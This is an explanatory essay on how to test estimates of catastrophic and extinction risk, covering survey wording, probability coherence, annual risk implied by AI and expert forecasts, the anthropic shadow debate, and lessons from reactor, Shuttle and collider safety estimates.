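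Wording affects AI researchers' estimates too. Grace and colleagues gave each participant one of three versions of their extinction question. The median answer was 5% for the version about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, and 10% for the version about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. The 2022 edition of the survey had the same two medians, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The inconsistency is between groups, since each participant saw only one version. Describing a specific route to disaster seems to have made the disaster more believable, a pattern psychologists have found on other topics and call the conjunction fallacy.

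The third version added "within the next 100 years" to the wording about AI advances. Its median was also 5%, and its mean was slightly lower (14.4% against 16.2%), as expected for a question with a deadline.

In another question in the survey, participants divided 100% among several long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, below the mean for each of the three versions of the extinction question, even though this category is at least as broad as extinction and participants were told to assume that AI would reach human level. People apparently give the worst outcome a lower probability when they also have to assign probabilities to the alternatives.

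Reusing an established question doesn't make results comparable if other things change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from Grace and colleagues. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the AI researchers in the earlier survey. But the audience had chosen to attend, they picked from bands instead of writing a number, and their question had an extra qualification in brackets. More than two years of AI progress also separated the surveys.

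### Coherence needs no outcome

Suppose a forecaster gives human extinction by some date a probability of 0.05 and survival 0.90. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 0.95, which makes them incoherent. Bruno de Finetti proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that gets a better total Brier score *whatever happens*.

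Here, one such set is 0.075 and 0.925, which splits the missing 0.05 equally between the two outcomes. The table shows the sum of the Brier scores for the two probabilities, and a lower sum is better.

| What happens | Score for 0.05 and 0.90 | Score for 0.075 and 0.925 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.01250 | 0.075² + 0.075² = 0.01125 |
| Humanity dies out | 0.95² + 0.90² = 1.71250 | 0.925² + 0.925² = 1.71125 |

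The coherent pair is better by 0.00125 in both cases. If we plot the probability of extinction on one axis and the probability of survival on the other, all coherent pairs lie on the straight line between (1, 0), for extinction, and (0, 1), for survival. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the point for the outcome that occurs. The incoherent forecast lies off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ends. By Pythagoras' theorem, the improvement is the square of the distance moved, 0.025² + 0.025² = 0.00125.

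Coherence can therefore be tested even for extinction, because 0.05 and 0.90 is the worse forecast whether or not humanity survives.

The theorem doesn't show that 7.5% is the right estimate of the risk. A forecaster who had thought hard about the 5% and carelessly about the 90% should keep the 5% and change the 90% to 95%. This change isn't guaranteed to improve the score, since the new estimates would score worse than the originals if humanity died out, but they match what the forecaster believes.

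### What the deadlines imply about each year

The same test applies to forecasts with several deadlines. A catastrophe by 2030 is also a catastrophe by 2050, so the later date can't have the lower probability. On 10 September 2026, the AI panel gave an AI-caused catastrophe a probability of 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The human experts gave 0.3%, 2% and 5% for the last three dates. Both sets of forecasts pass the test because their probabilities rise with each later date.

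Converting them into yearly risks is more informative. Take the panel's figures for 2031 to 2050. The chance of getting through 2030 safely is 0.9953 and the chance of getting through 2050 safely is 0.94, so someone who has reached 2031 has a 0.94/0.9953 = 94.4% chance of also reaching the end of 2050 without a catastrophe. Spread evenly over 20 years, the risk is

1 − (0.94/0.9953)^(1/20) = 0.29% a year.

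| Period | AI panel, risk per year | Human experts, risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | 0.11% | 0.07% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% | 0.09% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% | 0.06% |

The panel's estimate of annual risk rises about fourteenfold after the first 12 months, from 0.01% to an implied rate of about 0.14% a year for the rest of the period to 2030, and then doubles after 2030. The obvious explanation is growing AI capability, since it is much easier to imagine future AI systems killing 800 million people than present ones doing so. The models' other answers fit this explanation. When each model assumed that the capability of the best AI in six months' time would be at the 75th percentile of what it had forecast, the panel's estimate of the risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

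The yearly risk in the panel's forecasts halves after 2050. Better defences could explain this, but so could uncertainty about whether AI is dangerous. Suppose there is a 14.5% chance that AI carries a constant risk of 2.4% a year from 2031, and an 85.5% chance that it carries none. Together with the 0.47% risk up to 2030, this gives 6.0% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, which matches the panel's forecasts even though the risk doesn't change over time in either case. The average yearly risk falls because each safe year makes it less likely that AI is dangerous. The models may have produced their forecasts differently, but the fall doesn't show that the forecasts are inconsistent.

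The human experts' yearly risk also rises and then falls, but much less sharply. The two estimates differ most for 2031 to 2050, when the AI panel's rate is 3.3 times the experts' rate, compared with 1.7 times before and 2.2 times after. Anyone trying to explain the difference should therefore look for what the AI models forecast for the 2030s and 2040s that the human experts do not.

### Medians can break rules that every forecaster obeys

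Both numbers in the running pair are medians, which complicates the test because the medians of coherent forecasts need not sum to 100%. Suppose three forecasters each divide 100% among extinction, an extreme catastrophe with survivors, and neither. The first answers 10%, 0% and 90%, the second 0%, 10% and 90%, and the third 1%, 1% and 98%. The medians are 1%, 1% and 90%, which sum to 92%, while the means sum to 100%.

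Something like this may have happened in the 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement and the discussion below it report medians for particular causes of 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens, which add up to less than 0.5%. Other causes and the use of medians could each explain part of the gap, so the figures don't prove that any superforecaster was incoherent.

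Medians do preserve order. If every forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2050 at least as high a probability as one by 2030, the medians will be in that order too. The same holds for the rule that an AI-caused catastrophe can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. The AI panel's medians are consistent with that rule at all four deadlines. If they had broken either rule, at least one of the four models would have broken it too.

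When medians can distort a comparison, it is better to do the calculation for each forecaster before taking the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked how much of the total catastrophic risk this century comes from AI. It calculated each respondent's share and then took the median, which was 67% for experts who assumed rapid AI progress and about 30% for those who assumed slow progress.

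The LEAP experts also gave forecasts for different scenarios, and their overall forecast must be a weighted average of these. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid, and their overall forecast of 2% does fall between the two. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the 2% would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress. The corresponding forecasts for 2030 imply 24%, and those for 2100 imply 38%. These three implied probabilities should be equal because they all refer to progress by 2030, but medians and intermediate scenarios could explain a discrepancy this small. The experts' 5% for rapid progress is close to the AI panel's 6%, so part of the dispute may be about how fast AI will improve.

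### Consistency checks for AI forecasters

An AI model can answer thousands of related questions, so its coherence is easier to test than a person's. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed consistency checks for tasks where people can't tell whether a model's answer is correct. They found, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast sports records that got better and then worse over time, which is impossible because a record can't get worse.

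Paleka and colleagues turned these checks into a numerical measure in 2024. Suppose a model gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. A trader could sell the model a bet on each candidate for 60 cents, pay out one dollar on the winning bet and keep 20 cents whoever wins. A larger guaranteed profit means the model is less consistent. In their tests, more consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. Consistency is therefore some evidence of accuracy, but the tests used older models and ordinary questions, where a careless forecaster is likely to be both inconsistent and wrong.

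Researchers could easily test the AI panel more thoroughly by asking each model for the chance that no catastrophe happens, varying the death toll from 5% to 20% of humanity, and repeating the question in the "1 in X" format. The last test would show how much the 6% depends on the form of the question.

Even demanding checks can only reveal conflicts between a forecaster's own numbers. A forecaster who gives a catastrophe by 2050 a 0.1% chance and its absence 99.9% is coherent, as is one who says 10% and 90%. De Finetti's theorem gives no reason to prefer either, because it also implies that no other forecast can beat a coherent one in every outcome. The 0.1% forecast will score better if there is no catastrophe by 2050, and otherwise the 10% forecast will. You could even divide every catastrophe probability from the AI panel by a hundred, and the results would still pass the tests of order.

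The 6% and 2% estimates are both internally consistent, as far as the published figures show, and they answer nearly the same question. The two forecasters therefore really do disagree, and neither has made an arithmetical mistake that would settle the disagreement.

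## Check how the record of survival has been read

Humanity's long survival may be distorted evidence about extinction risk, because only survivors can observe it. Philosophers call this distortion an observation selection effect, and it matters because people often cite that survival to argue that a risk estimate is too high. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, points out that we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow but can't expect to find traces of one from yesterday, because it would have prevented us from existing today.

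If the distortion is large, low estimates based on history are too low, and a reader should move from the experts' 2% towards the AI panel's 6%. Researchers have argued for twenty years about whether it is large, and the critics now have the stronger case.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate the effect with a model of a single catastrophe. *P* is the probability that the catastrophe happens in some past period, and *Q* is the probability that observers survive it if it does. Their example is a supervolcanic eruption with *P* = 0.5 over a million years and *Q* = 0.1.

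Imagine a thousand planets like ours. Five hundred have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other five hundred have one, and only fifty of those keep their inhabitants. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50 have an eruption in their past. Among survivors, then, the share with an eruption on record is 50/550, or about 0.09, although the true probability was 0.5. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

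*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

The numerator is the probability that the catastrophe happens and observers survive it. The denominator is the probability that there are observers at all, either because nothing happened or because they survived. Dividing the true probability by the survivors' figure gives (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, which is 5.5 in this example. For rarer catastrophes the ratio approaches 1/*Q*, here 10, but never exceeds it. If nobody can survive the event, *Q* is zero and the ratio is infinite. Ćirković and colleagues write that in that case "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

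Researchers call the unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow. It matters most for hazards whose frequency scientists estimate from the Earth's own geology, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit the Earth within the last million years, humans would not be here to find the crater. Evidence from beyond the Earth reduces this problem. Astronomers can count asteroids near the Earth directly, and they can watch stars explode in other galaxies.

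### Survival is evidence too

The usual reply is a story that the philosopher John Leslie made famous. Fifty marksmen line up to execute you, and they all fire and miss. You couldn't have observed any other result, but it would be odd to accept that as the explanation. You should suspect that they missed on purpose. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) draws the same distinction in a debate about physics. A selection effect explains why nobody observes a lifeless world, but not why a world with life exists.

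Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* gives a version with numbers. You pick one of two guns at random for a game of Russian roulette. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, live, and can swap guns before a second round. About half of the players who always keep their gun survive both rounds, but only about one in 1,000 of those who always swap do, because they are sure to face the dangerous gun once. Swapping would make no difference if surviving the first round were not evidence about which gun you had, so a player who wants to live should treat it as evidence.

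Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, applies this reasoning to the volcano model and argues that two effects cancel. Long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. But given that people have survived, the record probably contains fewer eruptions than usual, which is a reason to think the true rate is higher than the recorded one. Accounting for both effects brings the estimate back to the recorded rate.

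Suppose a planet has survived eleven million-year periods, its inhabitants find traces of exactly one eruption, and they know that *Q* is 0.1. They want to compare two hypotheses, that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 and that it is 1/11.

| Evidence | Probability if *P* = 1/2 | Probability if *P* = 1/11 | Which hypothesis gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all eleven periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
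| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 0.39 | 0.099 | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row is the anthropic shadow. It favours the higher risk, but the first row outweighs it many times over. The combined odds of 72 to 1 are the same as for a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses, with no deaths involved. This is because once the inhabitants know there was one eruption, the chance of surviving it is 0.1 under both hypotheses, so it cancels.

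The figure of 5.5 is correct, but survivors can't use it to estimate *P* from their record. If they knew that *P* was 1/2, they should expect to find eruptions in only about one period in eleven. It doesn't follow that survivors who find one eruption in eleven periods should conclude that *P* is 1/2, since planets that dangerous hardly ever have survivors. Thomas attributes this error to base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

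He takes the same view of catastrophes that nobody survives. People who have lived through a thousand periods will necessarily find no such event in their past, but they should still be confident that it is rare, just as they would be confident that a coin is heavily biased after a thousand tails in a row. An estimate of zero is probably slightly too low in both cases, simply because no estimate can be lower.

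### The premise that divides the two sides

Nobody needs to dispute the arithmetic in the table. The probability of everything the inhabitants know is the product of its first two rows:

Pr(survival and record | *P*) = Pr(survival | *P*) × Pr(record | survival, *P*).

The anthropic shadow argument uses only the last factor. This is valid only if the probability of survival is the same whatever the risk, so that the first factor makes no difference. The two sides disagree about this premise. Defenders of the argument take their own survival as given, while critics say it might not have happened and was less likely if the risk was high.

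Crisford isolates the premise by imagining a catastrophe that never kills anyone but has some chance of turning the sky permanently green. People under a blue sky could make the same argument that their history must understate the number of catastrophes. They would be wrong, because a blue sky is evidence of few catastrophes. One reader of the essay replied that the comparison fails because we can never observe the equivalent of a green sky, so we should use only the probabilities that apply to survivors. The reader later withdrew the argument.

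Survival can count as evidence about the risk of a catastrophe even if the catastrophe would have removed the observer. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever the Earth's volcanoes did. Both know the whole history of the Earth. Jill can plainly count the Earth's survival as evidence, because she could have looked through her telescope and found a dead planet. Jack couldn't have found himself on a dead planet, but he and Jill know all the same facts about volcanoes. The main thing he knows and she doesn't is "I am Jack", and it is hard to see how he could learn anything about eruptions from that. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, whether or not they could easily have had other evidence.

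This conclusion might seem to depend on a particular theory of how to reason from one's own existence. Two theories dominate the subject. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if someone had first picked a possible world according to its prior probability, and then picked you at random from its observers. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you also give worlds extra weight in proportion to how many observers they contain.

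In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023), Jessica Taylor applied both self-sampling and self-indication to the Cold War. In her example, a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and the two are equally likely at the start. A billion people live before the war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Before considering that the war is over, someone using self-sampling gives the high-risk hypothesis 50%, and someone using self-indication gives it 43.6%, because high-risk worlds have fewer people on average. Survival had a 1% chance under the high risk and a 90% chance under the low one, so once both consider that they live after the war, they reach odds of 90 to 1 for the low risk. Their answers differ only when the worlds that remain possible have different populations, and here all of those worlds have two billion people.

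Taylor had expected self-sampling to support the shadow but found that it didn't. Crisford found that the shadow does hold under two extra assumptions: that there are a very large number of inhabited planets, and that we should count ourselves as a random pick only from observers at the same point in their planet's history as us. Some planets will then have survivors at that point whether the risk is high or low, and everyone in the group is a survivor by definition, so our survival is no evidence about whether the risk is high or low.

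The many planets are plausible enough, but the narrow group, or reference class, is much harder to defend. It isn't clear whether "the same point" means 4.5 billion years after a planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after the first language. Adding people who lived earlier to the class makes survival informative again. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026), which studies what the Earth can tell us about life elsewhere, finds that the choice of reference class doesn't affect its conclusions as long as the class is large enough, so its result doesn't support an argument that needs a small one.

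The critics' case also rests on a disputable premise. Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to the known chances in the ordinary situation where they already know who and when they are. Others would apply the chances earlier, in an imaginary state where people know the facts about the world but not which person they are. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) shows how this choice changes the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 100 billion people will ever live and a 50% chance that 100 quadrillion will. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. Under self-sampling, this is a million times more probable if the total is small, so you should be almost certain that humanity will end early. This is the Doomsday Argument. Thomas's rule leaves the probability at 50%, because that is the chance and you now know your place in history.

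Someone who accepts the Doomsday Argument has a reason to raise every estimate of extinction risk, but that reason does not depend on gaps in the record of past catastrophes.

### Estimates designed to avoid the effect

Some researchers looked for evidence that the anthropic shadow couldn't distort. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) wanted to bound the rate of cosmic disasters without relying on the Earth's survival. They argued that even if a typical region of the universe became sterile every 10,000 years, the Earth could have survived through extreme luck, so its survival alone couldn't rule out such a high rate.

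For most disasters, researchers could look for evidence on other planets. For example, we know that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, because we would still notice its gravity. Vacuum decay is harder to check. This hypothetical change in the state of empty space would destroy everything it reached, and it would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen to another planet before it reached Earth.

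Tegmark and Bostrom solved this problem by using the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. To calculate the strength of this effect, they multiplied an estimate of when habitable planets form by e^(−*t*/*τ*), the probability that a region lasts until time *t* if disasters come once every *τ* years on average. The shorter *τ* is, the less likely an observer is to live on a planet that formed as late as ours. They ruled out an average interval below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, and below 1.1 billion years at 99.9%.

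The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that a planet's date of formation is no evidence of how often most disasters happen. An asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, planets that formed early and planets that formed late have the same chance of surviving their first 4.6 billion years, so frequent impacts wouldn't make early planets any more common among survivors. Kent is right about this, but his objection applies much less to vacuum decay, which would also stop planets from forming later in the region it destroyed.

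Thomas thinks Tegmark and Bostrom's indirect method was unnecessary. If survival counts as evidence, we can use the whole 13.7 billion years in which no vacuum decay has reached us. That excludes an average interval below about 4.5 billion years at the 95% level, a tighter bound than Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion.

Bounds like these can sometimes be applied to human technology, but only when similar events have already happened many times in nature. Some physicists worried that particle colliders might set off vacuum decay, but cosmic rays produce similar collisions all the time. Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that if natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as colliders to cause a disaster, the risk from colliders is below one in a trillion a year. Kent replied that the safety study behind the factor of 1,000 supports only a factor of ten on its most cautious assumptions.

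### Bounds on natural extinction

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked how high the yearly risk could be, given how long humans have lasted. If the risk is a constant *μ* per year, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so we can be nearly certain that the risk is lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so a higher risk is unlikely but not absurd.

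| Record of survival | Yearly risk likely below | Yearly risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years (an older fossil from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These bounds cover every natural cause of extinction at once, including those nobody has thought of. Even the 1 in 87,000 bound implies a risk of less than 0.03% between 2026 and 2050.

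Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested whether a selection effect could have made the bounds too low. Perhaps a species needs a long time to develop language, writing and science, so any species able to study its own past will already have survived for a long time. In the simplest of their four models, the ability to do science arrives by chance, with the same probability every year. However slowly it tends to arrive, the 1 in 87,000 bound never rises above about 1 in 53,000, and the 1 in 14,000 bound hardly changes.

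The effect is small because a high extinction rate makes a long record of survival unlikely, even among species that live to study it. Suppose a species typically dies out within 1,000 years but would typically need a million years to develop science. The rare species that manage it will be those that got there unusually fast, so their scientists will find a record of about 1,000 years, far shorter than the 200,000 years human scientists find.

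The bias becomes severe only if science almost never arrives early. In the most extreme model, it always takes the same time to arrive. If that time is close to 200,000 years, the record carries no information under the method Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use, but they consider a fixed time implausible. Modern behaviour such as art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but signs of it in parts of Africa date from 164,000 years ago. A process whose timing varied by more than 100,000 years doesn't look fixed. Thomas goes further and argues that even the fixed-time model needs no correction. If science takes 200,000 years and we have it, our ancestors survived for 200,000 years, which would have been very unlikely if the risk were high.

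Evidence from other species is a better test, because our existence depends much less on what happened to them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates of mammal extinction rates, the highest of which is about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well within their bounds. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

Evidence from other species also helps us judge how close the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago came to wiping out humans. Ćirković and colleagues describe it as perhaps the one existential catastrophe that almost happened, and some researchers think it cut the human population to about 1,000. If our ancestors survived that narrowly by luck, we would expect other large mammals to have fared worse. But most of the great apes show no sign of a population collapse then, and archaeologists have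 found that human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

### Decades without nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow argument might say that this proves nothing about the risk, because if a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be alive to examine the record.

Even if we accept the anthropic shadow in full, it has little effect here, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause human extinction. The chance that humanity survives one, *Q*, is then 0.999. The record can understate the frequency of nuclear war by a factor of at most 1/*Q*, which here is 0.1%. If one nuclear war in ten killed everyone, the limit would be about 11%. Taylor relays a related point from Michael Vassar that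 if nuclear wars were common and people usually rebuilt afterwards, most people would live after the first one, and we would expect to find traces of it.

So the eighty years without nuclear war count as evidence in the ordinary way, though they are weaker evidence than they may seem. If the risk had been 5% every year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for eighty years would be under 2%. At 3% a year it would be about 9%, and at 1% it would be 45%. The record therefore makes an annual risk of 5% hard to believe but is quite consistent with 1%. It also covers very different periods, so the risk in 2026 may not be close to the average.

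Near misses provide evidence that a count of peaceful years leaves out. CodeSOTA's *anthropic shadow*, an unsigned web page, lists the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Able Archer exercise of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket incident, and raises the question of how many more near misses might be hidden from us because they ended in extinction in other timelines. That question confuses near misses in our own history with extinctions in other timelines. Every close call in our history left survivors, so selection can't have removed any from the archives, although government secrecy may well have removed some.

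It is hard to judge how close each crisis came to war. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If three independent crises each had a one-in-three chance of ending in war, the chance of escaping war in all three would be 30%. If each had only a 1% chance, it would be 97%. The peaceful outcomes therefore favour the lower estimate by little more than 3 to 1, and someone who had good reasons for Kennedy's odds shouldn't abandon them just because no war followed. Details such as what orders commanders received and which safeguards failed are likely to be more informative than the outcomes.

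Kennedy's odds also show that the natural record is a poor guide to the dangers humans create. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would end humanity, a one-in-three chance of war puts the risk of extinction in 1962 at about 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times the highest yearly risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider compatible with our species' natural history.

### The short record of AI

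Both sides of the dispute about the anthropic shadow agree that deep history provides little evidence about the risks of new technology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bounds to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, and they name artificial general intelligence among the dangers that future technology could bring. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that become possible only after certain inventions. No highly capable AI has ever arisen naturally, so there is no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence about particle colliders.

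The remaining record, since capable AI systems appeared, covers about four years, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If the risk on each estimate had applied evenly to those years too, surviving them would favour the experts' 2% over the panel's 6% by a factor of less than 1.01. The true factor is probably even closer to 1, because the AI systems of 2022 were much less capable than those the forecasters are worried about. Someone who thinks survival should never count as evidence would ignore this factor, but that would hardly change the comparison.

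The shadow also hides only events that leave no observers. Both estimates are mainly about a catastrophe with survivors, who would know about it. People would also know about an AI disaster that killed thousands, so the absence of such disasters so far is ordinary evidence about AI, and forecasters can use it without correction.

"We wouldn't be here otherwise" is therefore not a good reason for a forecaster to raise an estimate from 2% towards 6%. It is equally mistaken to defend the 2% by citing our species' 200,000 years of survival, because AI did not exist for nearly all of that time.

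## Check the model or argument that produced the number

Since the record of survival hardly helps us choose between 6% and 2%, a reader has to look at how each number was produced. Most estimates combine parts such as a law of physics, a failure rate or a guess about how governments will react. People may have tested some of those parts many times, even when nobody can yet test the whole estimate. An estimate deserves more trust when it depends more on tested parts.

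### From orbits to intuition

Estimates of asteroid impact risk are the best case. On 18 February 2025 NASA gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032, up from about 1% in late January. Within days the figure fell below 0.3%, and by the end of the month it was about 0.004%.

The rise and sudden fall follow from how astronomers calculate these probabilities. Many slightly different orbits fit the first observations, so on the date of the possible impact the asteroid could be anywhere along a long strip of space. Suppose all positions on the strip are equally likely. If the strip is a hundred times as long as the Earth is wide, and the Earth lies on it, the chance of a hit is 1%. Further observations shorten the strip. While the Earth still lies on it, the chance rises, reaching 3.1% when the strip is 32 times the Earth's width. Then the strip shrinks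 until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance drops sharply. The 3.1% was a reasonable estimate given the evidence available on 18 February, and for most asteroids with a similar rating, the estimate should end up near zero.

Astronomers can trust this method without having seen 2024 YR4 hit anything, because the same equations correctly predict the positions of planets, moons and spacecraft every day. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) divides a calculation of this kind into a theory (here gravity), a model (which bodies to include, and their positions, velocities and masses) and the arithmetic. For an asteroid, people have tested all three. Even so, the calculation gives only the chance of an impact. As titotal points out, the chance that humanity would deflect a large asteroid is just as important, and there is no reliable data on that.

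Engineers have few records of nuclear plants melting down, so they draw a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks a disaster into the failures that would have to combine to cause it. They then estimate how often each valve, pump or switch fails and combine the rates. Suppose a plant that loses outside power needs at least one of two backup generators, and each fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. That figure depends on the assumption of independence as well as on the tested failure rate of each generator.

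Forecasters of new technology usually have no failure rates to combine. They can still split the disaster into steps and judge the probability of each, which at least lets other people see where they disagree. Or they can skip the steps and state a number. Scribner calls p(doom) a best guess and says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

Guesses of this kind can be badly wrong even when the guesser is trying to be modest. titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and has to say how likely Yellowstone is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Ed's guess is too high because he treated his ignorance as evidence of danger. The same mistake could inflate a forecast about AI, where there is no scientific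 estimate to compare it with.

### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

Some fault-tree estimates are old enough to check against what has happened since. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US government in 1975, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect about one core to have melted. At least five have, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

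The study's total was probably too low, but the operating record alone doesn't prove it. Three of the five cores that melted were at Fukushima, so the five meltdowns came from only three accidents. At the study's rate, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents. The study also analysed two American plants, while Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design.

The details of the accidents are more informative. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators at once. In the example above, suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that whatever cuts the power floods both generators. The chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. The original estimate was too low by a factor of eleven, even though its generator failure rates were correct, because the tree left out a shared cause. The 1975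 study did consider earthquakes and floods but judged that they would add little to the risk.

The Three Mile Island accident reflects better on the study. A relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers when regulators were concentrating on large pipe ruptures. So a reader could have learned a lot from the branches of the tree while distrusting the total. A 1978 review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly concluded that the study had greatly understated its margin of error.

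The Space Shuttle is a clearer case. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. He noted that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA lost two in 135 flights, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

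The probability of exactly two losses in 135 Shuttle flights is 24% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000. The Bayes factor is therefore around 260,000 in favour of the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. For the running pair, the same calculation gives a Bayes factor of at most 3, because 2050 provides only one trial instead of 135.

Even before the *Challenger* accident, the record of earlier rocket flights gave people reason to think the engineers' estimate was closer. Feynman's report cites a safety officer who had studied nearly 2,900 of those flights and counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Anyone claiming 1 in 100,000 had to explain why the Shuttle would be four thousand times safer than that. Forecasters have no comparable record of earlier AI systems as capable as the ones that worry them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the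 *Challenger* warnings with warnings about AI, points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, but it understates the difference when it argues that the two cases differ only in degree.

The causes of both losses were already visible. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets before one failed on *Challenger*, and insulating foam had struck Shuttles before a piece broke *Columbia*'s wing. NASA came to accept both problems because earlier flights had returned safely. A model could have included both causes, but the low estimate left them out.

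### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues expressed this problem as a formula. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the report's argument is sound. The reader wants P(*X*), the overall chance of the catastrophe. The report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance if the argument is sound, because no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is unsound.

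Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and their probabilities add up:

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*).

The chance of two things both being true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

When a report's estimate is tiny, the risk from its argument being wrong can be much larger than the estimate itself. Ord and colleagues apply this to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, which some people feared could create "strangelets", clumps of exotic matter that would convert the Earth into more of the same. An influential safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with around 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one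 mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis reported.

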